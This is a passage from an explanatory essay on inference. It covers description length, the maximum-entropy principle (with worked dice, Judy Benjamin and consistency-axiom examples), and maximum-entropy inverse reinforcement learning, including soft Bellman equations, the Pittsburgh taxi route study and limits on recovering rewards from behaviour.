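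loss of their method − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant,

where loss is again −log of the probability given to x, and I(p : x | q) is the information about x that is in p but not in q. A rival can do much better only if its code already contains information about the record that the observer lacks.

The original choice of machine matters less here, because q can contain interpreters for other languages and a short program can select any of them. But the constant still depends on the machine, and observers with different information will rank hypotheses differently. An observer who knows both ways of describing turns can state "always left" and "always west" in about the same number of bits. The method then gives almost even odds at C, unless q contains other information about how such agents behave.

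The remaining defence is that the languages people use in practice weren't built to favour particular answers and usually agree. Sterkenburg describes some evidence for this from a 2025 experiment, in which Chris Mingard and colleagues gave neural networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. Functions that were simple by a standard compression method appeared exponentially more often, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

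*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a related result for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights with limited precision. In suitable units, the smallest total size of the weights needed to compute a function approaches K/log₂ K as the function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows. Although weights and programs are very different languages, both give the same answer about which of two functions is simpler when both functions are complex and one is much more complex than the other.

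Neither result helps when two hypotheses differ in length by only a few bits. The April 2026 version of *The Wrong Razor* objects that even with a natural machine, the ranking of policies for an agent that acts depends on the machine. An observer can at least check whether the language matters by stating the leading hypotheses in several ordinary languages. A patternless list of a thousand turns will be longer than "always left" in all of them. If "always left" is shorter than "always west" in some languages and longer in others, the observer would learn more from finding out whether the agent carries a compass than from comparing lengths.

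## What does the maximum-entropy principle add?

Weakness and description length compare hypotheses that either permit a behaviour or forbid it. If a counter at door C shows that 70% of the agent's turns there were left turns, a hypothesis that permits both directions leaves out the 70%, but a probability distribution can include it.

Many distributions may fit what an observer knows, and the maximum-entropy principle is a rule for choosing one of them. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, recommends the one with the greatest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the evidence. The evidence has to be *testable*, meaning that the observer can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable. As an example of untestable evidence, Jaynes gives the news that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100.

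### A die with an average of 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the principle with the Brandeis dice problem, which van Enk (2014) discusses in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*. Someone throws a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5. A fair die would average 3.5, so this one is probably loaded, but we can't tell how from the average alone. Half the throws could be 4s and half 5s, or 30% could be 1s and 70% 6s.

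Write pₖ for the probability of face k. The task is to maximise −Σ pₖ log pₖ while keeping the total probability at 1 and the average at 4.5. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each condition to the expression, multiplied by an unknown number:

−Σ pₖ log pₖ + α(Σ pₖ − 1) + λ(Σ k pₖ − 4.5).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pₖ is zero. With natural logarithms, this means

−log pₖ − 1 + α + λk = 0,

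and solving for pₖ gives

pₖ = exp(λk) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λk).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An average of 4.5 requires λ to be about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it. The probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die and 1 for an even split between 4s and 5s.

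The same steps work for any number of averages. If the observer knows the average values of several functions f₁, f₂ and so on, the maximum-entropy distribution has the form exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) / Z. Distributions of this form make up an *exponential family*.

### Counting arrangements

Jaynes argued for the principle partly by counting the ways a set of results could come about. Suppose 20 throws of a die average 4.5. Ten 4s and ten 5s can come in 184,756 different orders. One 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s, which is close to the maximum-entropy distribution, can come in about 168 billion orders, or 907,200 times as many.

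For M throws with mₖ throws of face k, the number of orders is

W = M! / (m₁! m₂! … m₆!).

As M grows, (log W)/M approaches the entropy of the observed frequencies. The frequencies with the greatest entropy can therefore arise in the most ways, and the ratio of their W to that of any other frequencies grows exponentially with M.

More sequences of die rolls produce the maximum-entropy frequencies than any others, so these frequencies are the most likely if every sequence with the right average is equally likely. Jaynes adds the condition that the observer must have included every constraint that operates in the experiment. If the die has only 4s and 5s on it, it is irrelevant that 168 billion sequences would produce the maximum-entropy frequencies on an ordinary die.

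Jaynes regards a failed prediction as useful because it suggests that the observer has missed a constraint. His example is the physicist Willard Gibbs, whose maximum-entropy calculations gave the wrong heat capacities around 1900. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which physicists discovered as they developed quantum theory.

### Consistency axioms

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued for the principle from requirements that a consistent method of inference must meet. It should give one answer to each problem, and the answer shouldn't depend on how the possibilities are labelled. If the evidence concerns separate groups of possibilities, or independent systems, handling each part alone should give the same result as handling them all together. They concluded that the only rules that meet these requirements are maximising entropy and any rule that always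 gives the same answers as maximising entropy does.

Jos Uffink later found a hidden assumption in their proof. As *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) explains, Shore and Johnson treated two systems as independent whenever the evidence about each came separately, even if nothing guaranteed their independence. Without that step, the axioms allow any rule that maximises

(Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive q, and the usual entropy ranking is the limiting case as q approaches 1.

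In the doors example, suppose the observer knows that the agent goes left 70% of the time at C and 70% of the time at D, but knows nothing about how the two turns are related. The table compares the usual answer with the answer for q = 2.

| Turns at C and D | Usual entropy | q = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| left, left | .49 | .45 |
| left, right | .21 | .25 |
| right, left | .21 | .25 |
| right, right | .09 | .05 |

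Under the usual rule, knowing the turn at C does not help predict the turn at D. Under the other rule, the chance of a left turn at D is 64% after a left turn at C and 83% after a right turn.

*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) describes the long debate that followed. Pressé and colleagues objected that alternatives of this kind introduce biases that the data don't warrant, which seems right for the two doors. Defenders of the wider family of entropies reply that the original axioms allow it, and they use it for systems whose parts interact strongly. Singling out the usual entropy requires assuming that systems are unrelated unless the evidence connects them. That assumption is a reasonable default for two dice, but less so for two turns by the same agent.

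Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, corrected a different error in their treatment of updating from a prior distribution. For a finite list of possibilities, they needed an additional axiom that an estimate shouldn't change when new information already agrees with it. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, reports that maximum entropy is the only method that satisfies another set of common-sense principles, and argues that a single principle is enough. Paris acknowledges that the result holds in a "rather narrow context".

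### The worst-case argument

A forecaster must announce a probability for each face of the die, then loses −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability announced for the face that comes up. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution has an average of 4.5. In 1979, Flemming Topsøe showed that announcing the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the greatest expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof for cases like this one in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004).

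In natural logarithms, the loss from announcing the maximum-entropy distribution is log Z − λk when face k comes up. The expected loss depends only on the average of k, so it is the same for every distribution that averages 4.5. It is 2.33 bits, the entropy of the announced distribution, whether the die shows only 4s and 5s or only 1s and 6s. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, the worst-case expected loss is more than 2.33 bits, because the true distribution might be the maximum-entropy one, and announcing a distribution other than the true one always increases the expected loss.

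Unlike Jaynes's counting argument, this one doesn't require sequences to be equally likely, but it does require that the stated average is correct, that the forecaster cares about the worst case, and that logarithmic loss is the right measure. Grünwald and Dawid show that other losses have their own entropies. For the Brier score, which squares the errors in the forecast, the entropy is 1 − Σ p². Maximising it at C and D gives the q = 2 column of the table, so a rule that looked strange as a description of the agent can be the cautious choice for a forecaster judged by the Brier score.

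They neither advocate nor criticise the principle, and note that worst-case reasoning has its own problems. An observer with good reason to think the die shows mostly 6s would be unwise to ignore that just because something worse is possible.

### Entropy and weakness

When hypotheses only permit or forbid behaviours, we can treat each one as a uniform distribution over the behaviours it permits. Ranking them by entropy is then the same as ranking them by weakness. A distribution that gives probability only to members of an extension E has an entropy of at most log |E|, which it reaches only if it is uniform, and log |E| rises with |E|. For example, the hypotheses that permit one, four and sixteen complete behaviours at the doors have entropies of 0, 2 and 4 bits.

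An average can be a hard constraint on a series of throws, but not on a single throw, where all six faces remain possible. Two throws that average 4.5 must be 3 and 6 or 4 and 5, in either order. If those four sequences are equally likely, each throw has a 1/4 chance of landing on each face from 3 to 6. For four throws, 80 sequences average 4.5.

| Face | Two throws | Four throws | Maximum entropy |
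|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | .038 | .054 |
| 2 | 0 | .075 | .079 |
| 3 | .250 | .125 | .114 |
| 4 | .250 | .188 | .165 |
| 5 | .250 | .262 | .240 |
| 6 | .250 | .312 | .347 |

As the series gets longer, the probabilities for one throw approach the maximum-entropy distribution. For a very long series, the principle therefore gives the same result as a uniform distribution over the extension of "these throws average 4.5".

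For a single throw, however, weakness doesn't distinguish the maximum-entropy distribution from any other that gives every face some probability, since they all allow the same six outcomes. Entropy does, and maximizing it also gives a forecast, such as the even odds at C when the observer has no count of past turns.

The maximum-entropy principle does not support a general preference for weak hypotheses, because it compares only distributions that satisfy the same evidence. Jaynes imagines two people, one who knows two averages and one who also knows a third. The better-informed person's distribution can never have the greater entropy, and usually has less, but nobody would discard the third average to get more entropy. Likewise, the principle gives an observer no reason to reject evidence that the agent always goes left. The size principle does compare constraints, but it penalises a hypothesis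 by log |E| for each observation, the same quantity that a preference for weak hypotheses rewards.

### The least committed distribution can also fit best

Statisticians often choose a distribution by *maximum likelihood*, which means taking the one that gives the data the highest probability. Within an exponential family, this rule agrees with the rule of spreading probability as widely as possible, although the two sound like opposites.

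Suppose a series of throws averages 4.5, and the observer considers only distributions of the form exp(λk)/Z(λ). The log-likelihood per throw is

4.5λ − log Z(λ).

The slope of the log-likelihood per observation, with respect to λ, is 4.5 minus the average that the distribution predicts. The likelihood is therefore highest when the predicted average is also 4.5, which again makes λ about 0.371. Methods for inferring rewards from sequences of actions rely on the same match between predicted and observed averages.

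Maximum entropy chooses the most spread-out of all the distributions that average 4.5, while maximum likelihood chooses the best-fitting member of the exponential family, whatever its average. Both rules choose the same distribution, the only one that belongs to both sets. Distributions outside the exponential family can fit the record better. If the record consists of ten 4s and ten 5s, encoding it takes 1 bit per throw with an even split between those faces, compared with 2.33 with the maximum-entropy distribution. An observer who has the full record can see that only those two faces came up, which the average doesn't show.

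### Averages from small samples

The die calculation treats 4.5 as the exact expected value, but the observer only has the average of some throws. Two throws, a 4 and a 5, would give the same loaded die as ten thousand throws averaging 4.5, although a fair die totals nine or more on two throws 28% of the time.

In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) objects that the principle does not require an observer to equate expected values with sample averages. Other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities.

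One reply is to loosen the constraint. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, treat information about expected values as an exact or approximate restriction on the prior. After two throws, for example, an observer might allow any average within one standard error of 4.5, or roughly 3.3 to 5.7. A fair die's average of 3.5 falls inside that range, and a fair die has the greatest entropy, so the principle now selects it. After ten thousand throws, a range of two standard errors runs only from about 4.47 to 4.53, and the answer stays close to the original. This is much more sensible, but the principle doesn't determine the width of the range, so the observer has to choose it.

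### Conflict with Bayesian updating

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony pointed out a conflict between the principle and Bayesian reasoning. An observer who follows the principle gives each face of the die a probability of 1/6 before learning the average. A Bayesian who expects to learn the average must give each face a probability equal to a weighted mean of the probabilities they would give it after learning each possible average.

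The die can't meet this condition. Every maximum-entropy distribution for a given average has pₖ proportional to xᵏ, where x is some positive number, and x is 1 only when the average is 3.5. For every other value,

x + x⁶ − x³ − x⁴ = x(1 − x²)(1 − x³) > 0.

If the average roll of a die is anything other than 3.5, maximum entropy makes 1 and 6 together more likely than 3 and 4 together. When the average is 4.5, for example, their probabilities are .40 and .28. The observer therefore knows in advance that learning any average except 3.5 will make the first pair more likely, but currently considers the two pairs equally likely. These probabilities are consistent only if the observer is already certain that the average is 3.5.

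Teddy Seidenfeld developed the conflict further in the 1980s, and Grünwald and Dawid accept that it carries over to their general theory. One possible reply follows Jaynes's own practice of using an average to set up a prior and then applying Bayes' theorem to any data that follow. On this view, the average is part of the problem's description, and there were no earlier probabilities for it to contradict. That reply works for someone who never considered other averages, but not for an observer who has been waiting for a counter to be read and so needs a prior over what it might show.

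In *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, Frieden (1985) solved the die problem with Bayesian methods and got answers that "depart radically" from Jaynes's. The size of the difference depends on the prior and on how one treats the reported average. If an observer starts with a uniform prior over all sets of six probabilities and then learns that the expected value is exactly 4.5, the resulting mean probabilities are about .062, .078, .103, .153, .261 and .342, quite close to the maximum-entropy ones.

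### Judy Benjamin

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, Bas van Fraassen (1981) tested the principle on a case in which someone learns a conditional probability. Judy Benjamin, a character from the film *Private Benjamin*, is lost during war games. Her Blue Army holds half the territory and the Red Army holds the other half, and each half has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. An officer then tells her by radio that, if she is in Red territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its headquarters area.

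Most people think that this shouldn't affect her chance of being in Blue territory. The principle raises it.

| Area | Before | Intuitive answer | Maximum entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue territory | .500 | .500 | .532 |
| Red headquarters | .250 | .375 | .351 |
| Red Second Company | .250 | .125 | .117 |

The message forces Judy to divide her probability for Red territory unevenly, which lowers the entropy. She can regain some entropy by moving probability to Blue territory, where an even division is still allowed. A more one-sided message produces a larger shift. If the officer gives 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue territory rises to about .58, and it approaches 2/3 as the officer's figure approaches 1.

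Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, point out that any uneven odds raise the chance that Judy is in Blue territory, whichever Red area they favour. If she knew that a message with uneven odds was coming, she could predict this increase before hearing it, much as with the 1 and 6 on the die.

Peter Williams replied to van Fraassen that the limiting case supports the principle. If the probability of the headquarters area given Red territory is 1, Judy has learned that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning removes that area's probability of 1/4 and leaves Blue territory with 2/3, as the principle does. A rule that kept Blue territory at 1/2 would either contradict conditioning in this case or have to jump from 1/2 to 2/3 when the conditional probability reached 1.

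Grove and Halpern question whether the limiting message means the same as "you are not in the Red Second Company area". They treat the message as a report of the officer's beliefs. Judy starts with a uniform distribution over the officer's possible beliefs, conditions on the report, and trusts the officer. Her probability of being in Blue territory then stays at 1/2 for every message of this form. They acknowledge that this result depends on several assumptions, including that the officer could only have sent messages of this kind.

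Others still disagree about the case. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) defend the intuitive answer using Jeffrey's rule, which extends conditioning to evidence that changes some probabilities without making anything certain. According to *Updating Probabilities* (2014), maximum-entropy updating itself generalises Jeffrey's rule. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy after all.

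Judy also needs to know how likely the officer's evidence was to arise in Blue territory, which the message leaves out. Suppose the evidence was three times as likely to arise in the Red headquarters area as in the Red Second Company area. If it was as likely to arise in Blue territory as in the Red headquarters area, her chance of being in Blue territory rises to .6. If it was only as likely to arise in Blue territory as in the Red Second Company area, the chance falls to 1/3. The intuitive answer is right if the likelihood in Blue territory is halfway between the two. Maximum entropy is easy to apply because it gives one answer regardless of where the evidence came from, but for the same reason its answer is hard to trust in cases like this.

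### Where does the base measure come from?

Like weakness, entropy depends on how finely the observer divides the possibilities, so distinguishing the three staircases at C lowers the greatest-entropy probability of a left turn from 1/2 to 1/4. Jaynes discusses the same problem for continuous quantities and replaces entropy with a relative version, which for a finite list is

−Σ p log(p/m).

Here m is a *base measure*, a weight for each possibility before any evidence. If left has a weight of 1/2 and each staircase has 1/6, the probability of left is 1/2 in both descriptions. The relation to weakness still holds, because the greatest relative entropy within an extension E is log m(E), where m(E) is the total weight of E's members.

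With no other evidence, the principle returns m, scaled to add up to 1. Jaynes therefore regarded m as describing complete ignorance, and used the problem's symmetries to find it. Suppose two people measure the rate of some random event with watches that run at different speeds. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they face the same problem and should use the same prior. This is possible only if the prior is proportional to 1 divided by the rate. Jaynes thought similar reasoning could resolve Bertrand's paradox about random chords.

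The method works when the problem statement makes clear which changes leave the problem the same. Jaynes accepts that if there are too few such changes, the prior remains partly undetermined. At C, an observer who thinks that swapping left and right would make no difference gives each a probability of 1/2, while one who thinks that swapping any two of the four exits would make no difference gives left a probability of 1/4. Which assignment is better depends on how the agent chooses its route, including whether it treats the staircases as different options.

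## How does maximum entropy turn behaviour into a policy and a reward?

An observer can collect averages about an agent, such as how often it turns left or takes a lit passage, and use them as we used the die's average. The greatest-entropy policy that matches these averages has a number for each one, like the λ in the die's distribution, and the observer can treat these numbers as a reward function.

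### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted machines to learn tasks such as highway driving from demonstrations. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but doubted that they could write down how much each consideration should count. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*,

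r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …,

and that only the weights are unknown. For example, one feature could be 1 when the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise.

A policy's *feature expectations* are the average discounted totals of each feature it produces. Its expected reward is the weighted sum of these totals, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward, whatever the weights. An imitator that matches the agent's feature expectations therefore does as well as the agent under the agent's own weights, even if nobody knows them. If the agent also cares about something missing from the list of features, such as noise, the imitator may do worse, but only by as much as the missing part can affect the reward.

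Many policies can match the same features. Suppose the only feature is "left turn", and 80% of the agent's turns are left turns. An imitator could toss a weighted coin at every door, or go right at every fifth door. It could also toss the coin once at the start and go that way at every door.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces a mixture of this last kind. It searches for weights under which the agent does better than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the agent more than a small lead over them. The imitator then picks one of these policies at random and keeps to it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the weights to a classifier that distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the imitator's. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the agent's reward.

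### Choosing among paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the weights are ambiguous as well as the policies. If every weight is zero, for instance, all behaviour is equally good, so the agent's behaviour is optimal. They proposed choosing the distribution over whole paths that has the greatest entropy among those that match the observed features. If every action has a certain outcome, the calculation is the same as for the die and gives

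P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z.

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.72 times as likely.

Some earlier methods applied a similar formula at each junction, using the value of the best route available after each turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before separating. The earlier methods give the first route a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Maximum entropy gives each route 1/3, so the driver takes the shared road two-thirds of the time.

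The inferred reward depends on how the observer divides the options, as the greatest-entropy forecast at C does. If the agent goes left at C half the time, an observer who treats left and right as the two options infers no preference. An observer who lists the three staircases on the right separately, and takes them to be equally good, must conclude from the same behaviour that going left is worth log 3, or about 1.10, more than any one staircase.

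### When outcomes are random

Paths can also depend on chance. For that case, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper proposed an approximation, which multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it. This can go badly wrong. Suppose going left has a reward of 0, while going right has an even chance of a reward of 5 or a loss of 100. The weights are

- left: e⁰ = 1
- right, with good luck: ½e⁵ ≈ 74
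- right, with bad luck: ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.

Under the approximation, the agent goes right almost 99% of the time, although going right loses 47.5 on average. The approximation treats the agent as if it could choose to be lucky in exchange for a small penalty. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a risky shortcut looks better than a safe path.

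Maximising the entropy of everything that happens, including chance events, causes a different problem. Suppose all rewards are zero, and going left leads to one room while going right leads to one of four others at random. Total entropy is greatest when the agent goes right 80% of the time, because this makes all five outcomes equally likely. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra uncertainty "bonus entropy", and warns that it leads to policies that seek out random surroundings only because they are random.

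Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved both problems by changing what to maximise. *Causal entropy* counts only the uncertainty in the agent's actions, given what has already happened when it takes them:

E[ −Σ βᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Future chance events can't influence an action, and their randomness earns no bonus. The agent now has an even chance of going left when all rewards are zero, and almost never takes the gamble that loses 47.5 on average.

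*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) showed that the worst-case argument for maximum entropy also supports causal entropy when a forecaster knows how actions affect the world and has to predict each action from what has happened so far. In simulated chases, where three agents moved around a small grid and their moves sometimes failed, causal entropy gave consistently better predictions than a method like the 2008 approximation. The test was reasonably fair because the agents used optimal policies with randomly chosen planning horizons instead of following the model.

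### The soft Bellman equations

For given rewards, three equations determine the policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q, the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. V is the value of being in a state, and the sum runs over the available actions. Subtracting V makes the action probabilities add up to 1.

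If V were the largest Q, these would be the ordinary Bellman equations, which describe an agent that always takes the best action. The logarithm of the sum is a "soft" maximum, which is never below the largest Q and, with two actions, exceeds it by at most log 2, or about 0.69. At each state, the policy maximises the expected Q plus the entropy of the action, and V is the maximum of that total.

The building with four doors makes an easy example. If every left turn is worth 1, every right turn 0, and β is 0.9, all the doors have the same value, so

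V = 0.9V + log(e + 1).

This gives V ≈ 13.1, and the agent turns left about 73% of the time. It collects a reward of about 7.3 on average, compared with 10 for the agent that always went left. The other 5.8 in V comes from entropy.

An observer works in the opposite direction, from probabilities to rewards. Suppose an agent makes a single choice at a door and goes left 80% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 4, so

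r(left) − r(right) = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

This assumes a *temperature* of 1. The temperature τ measures how random the agent's choices are for given rewards, and in general, the probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/τ). At a temperature of 2, the same behaviour implies a difference of 2 log 4, or about 2.77. We can't distinguish a mild preference at a low temperature from a strong one at a high temperature using the choices alone.

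When more choices follow, log 4 is the difference in Q between the turns, which includes the value of where each turn leads. Separating the immediate reward from that later value requires further assumptions, which affect how much of the reward an observer can recover.

### The learning loop

Someone who knows the features but not the weights can find them by trial and correction. The procedure, as Gleave and Toyer give it, is:

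1. Start with any weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations to get a policy.
3. Calculate how much of each feature the policy produces on average.
4. Raise the weights of features that the agent produced more often than the policy did, and lower the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the features match.

For the single choice, let the only feature be "left turn", with a starting weight of 0. The policy goes left 50% of the time and the agent 80%, so the gap is 0.3. Adding the gap raises the weight to 0.3, and the policy then goes left about 57% of the time. The next gap is about 0.23, which raises the weight to about 0.53. The weight keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts and approaches log 4.

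Each correction also makes the observed actions more likely, so matching features again gives the same result as maximising likelihood, as it did for the die. This holds only when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Researchers often replace the sum with a neural network and maximise likelihood directly. Gleave and Toyer say this appears to work well in practice, although the maximum-entropy argument no longer supports it.

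If the record shows only left turns, the loop keeps raising the weight forever, because no finite weight produces a left turn every time. A record of just two left turns would have this effect, even if the agent often goes right. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, which has the same purpose as allowing a range of averages after a few throws of a die. The observer again has to decide how strong to make the penalty.

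### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

Their map had over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The outcome of each turn was certain, so the problem with random outcomes didn't arise. To save time, they considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

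Each method received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route. The table shows how much of the actual route's distance the predictions matched, and how many trips they matched for at least 90% of the distance.

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
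| Junction by junction, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Junction by junction, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But its lead over the best junction-by-junction result was only about one percentage point of distance, and a rule that ignored the drivers' preferences and picked the fastest route already matched 72%. The gain in probability was larger. With natural logarithms, the actual routes were about 2.9 times as likely under maximum entropy, on a geometric average. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this column refers to the training trips or the test trips.)

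The experiment tested route predictions. The researchers also published the learned penalties for turns and road types, in seconds, but they had no independent measure of the drivers' preferences to check them against.

### Recent uses and extensions

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to fraud at the payment company Ant International. The agent is a fraudster, and an action is the next payment, including its amount, the card and device used, and the time since the last payment. One feature records whether the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device after a payment is rejected as risky.

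Their program takes the beginning of a real fraudulent sequence, generates a continuation, and compares its features with those of the real continuation. The program uses the difference to update the weights, which changes the policy, much as in the 2008 method. The policy then generates artificial fraud for training detectors. In tests at the company, this improved detection more than other ways of generating examples did. There are too many possible payments to list, so the policy chooses from a limited set of candidates proposed by another part of the program. As with the staircases, what counts as a spread-out choice depends on that set.

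Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend the mathematics in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, which studies large populations in which each agent responds to what the population does as a whole. Two 2025 papers by some of the same researchers covered discounted rewards, while this one covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Without a discount factor, each application of the soft Bellman equations no longer shrinks the gap between different starting guesses by a fixed proportion. The researchers restore this property by modifying the transition probabilities, and prove that their learning procedure converges. In simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice, the learned policies closely matched the original ones.

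### A summary of the data or a theory of the agent?

The formula exp(Q − V) can serve as an observer's summary of the data. The 80–20 policy is then a cautious forecast based on a few averages, and the agent itself might follow a fixed timetable. The weights are whatever numbers make the forecast's averages match the observed ones. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey take this view when they describe utilities as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions".

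The same formula can also be a claim that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that it takes better actions more often but not always. Gleave and Toyer use it this way when they explain that it can treat imperfect actions as random mistakes. In economists' models, the noise comes instead from a hidden bonus or penalty on each option that changes from one choice to the next, and the agent always picks the option that is best at the time. Kang proves that if these bonuses and penalties are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the economists' model gives exactly the same probabilities as a model of an agent that values entropy, so nobody can distinguish the two from a record of states and actions.

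A helper may need to know which explanation is correct. Suppose the agent goes left 80% of the time, and someone proposes bricking up the right-hand passage. We can set the reward at 0 for going right and 1.39 for going left.

| Why the agent sometimes goes right | Value with both passages | Value with left only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random mistakes | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| Changing hidden rewards | 1.61 | 1.39 |

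Closing the right-hand passage helps the agent if its right turns are mistakes, but harms it if it has a good reason each time it goes right. A forecaster can ignore this difference while both passages are open, because both explanations predict the same turns.

Treating variation in behaviour as random error can be useful when the variation really is random. Ziebart and colleagues showed this in 2010 with a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that hovered well, added noise to its actions, and recorded five poor flights. The best controller for the reward they inferred always hovered at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, because it left out the noise. But the researchers had added the random errors themselves, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent makes the same error every time.

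Suppose the left-hand passage at C is the shorter way to the canteen. The agent wants to get there quickly but wrongly believes that the right-hand passage is shorter, so it goes right on 18 of 20 visits. The formula gives turning right an advantage of log 9, or about 2.20. This is a fine summary of the behaviour, and a forecast of 90% right turns will do well as long as nothing changes.

The fitted reward gets the agent's goal backwards. The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they are independent and that better actions remain more common. If the agent's true preference for left were 1.39 and its right turns were independent mistakes, the record would be about nine billion times less likely than under the fitted reward. Further visits will only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. A helper who trusts the fitted reward might close the shorter passage. If someone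 puts up a sign showing the distances, the agent will start going left, but the fitted reward predicts that it will keep going right.

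## Which parts of a reward can be recovered from a known policy?

The inferred reward for the agent that misjudged the way to the canteen was wrong because the observer had the wrong planner. Many rewards would still fit even if the observer had the right planner and knew the agent's whole policy, with the exact probability of every action in every state.

A smaller building with two rooms, a library and a kitchen, keeps the calculations short. Each room has a green button and a red button. In either room, green takes the agent to the library and red takes it to the kitchen, so pressing green in the library leaves it there. The discount factor β is still 0.9.

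### A perfectly optimal agent

A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits anything an optimal agent does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and worked out which other rewards fit a given policy.

They considered rewards that depend only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition. Let R be the list of rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and P_a the same matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

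(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − βP_π)⁻¹R lists the discounted total that the agent can expect from each state under its policy. The condition therefore requires the agent's usual action to lead, on average, somewhere at least as valuable as any other action does.

For an agent that always presses green, this reduces to R(library) ≥ R(kitchen). Library and kitchen rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and −100, and 0 and 0. The policy shows that the library is at least as good as the kitchen, but not how large the difference is.

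Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing one of these rewards. They preferred the reward under which the agent's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, added up over all states, with a penalty λ on the size of the rewards. In the two rooms, the rule maximises

2(R(library) − R(kitchen)) − λ(|R(library)| + |R(kitchen)|).

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method assigns 1 to the library and −1 to the kitchen when λ is below 2, and 0 to both when λ is above 2. The strength of the inferred preference therefore depends on the limits and the penalty, which the agent's behaviour does not determine.

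Amin and Singh tested this rule on simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The largest error on any square was more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and penalty they tried.

### All the rewards that fit a soft policy

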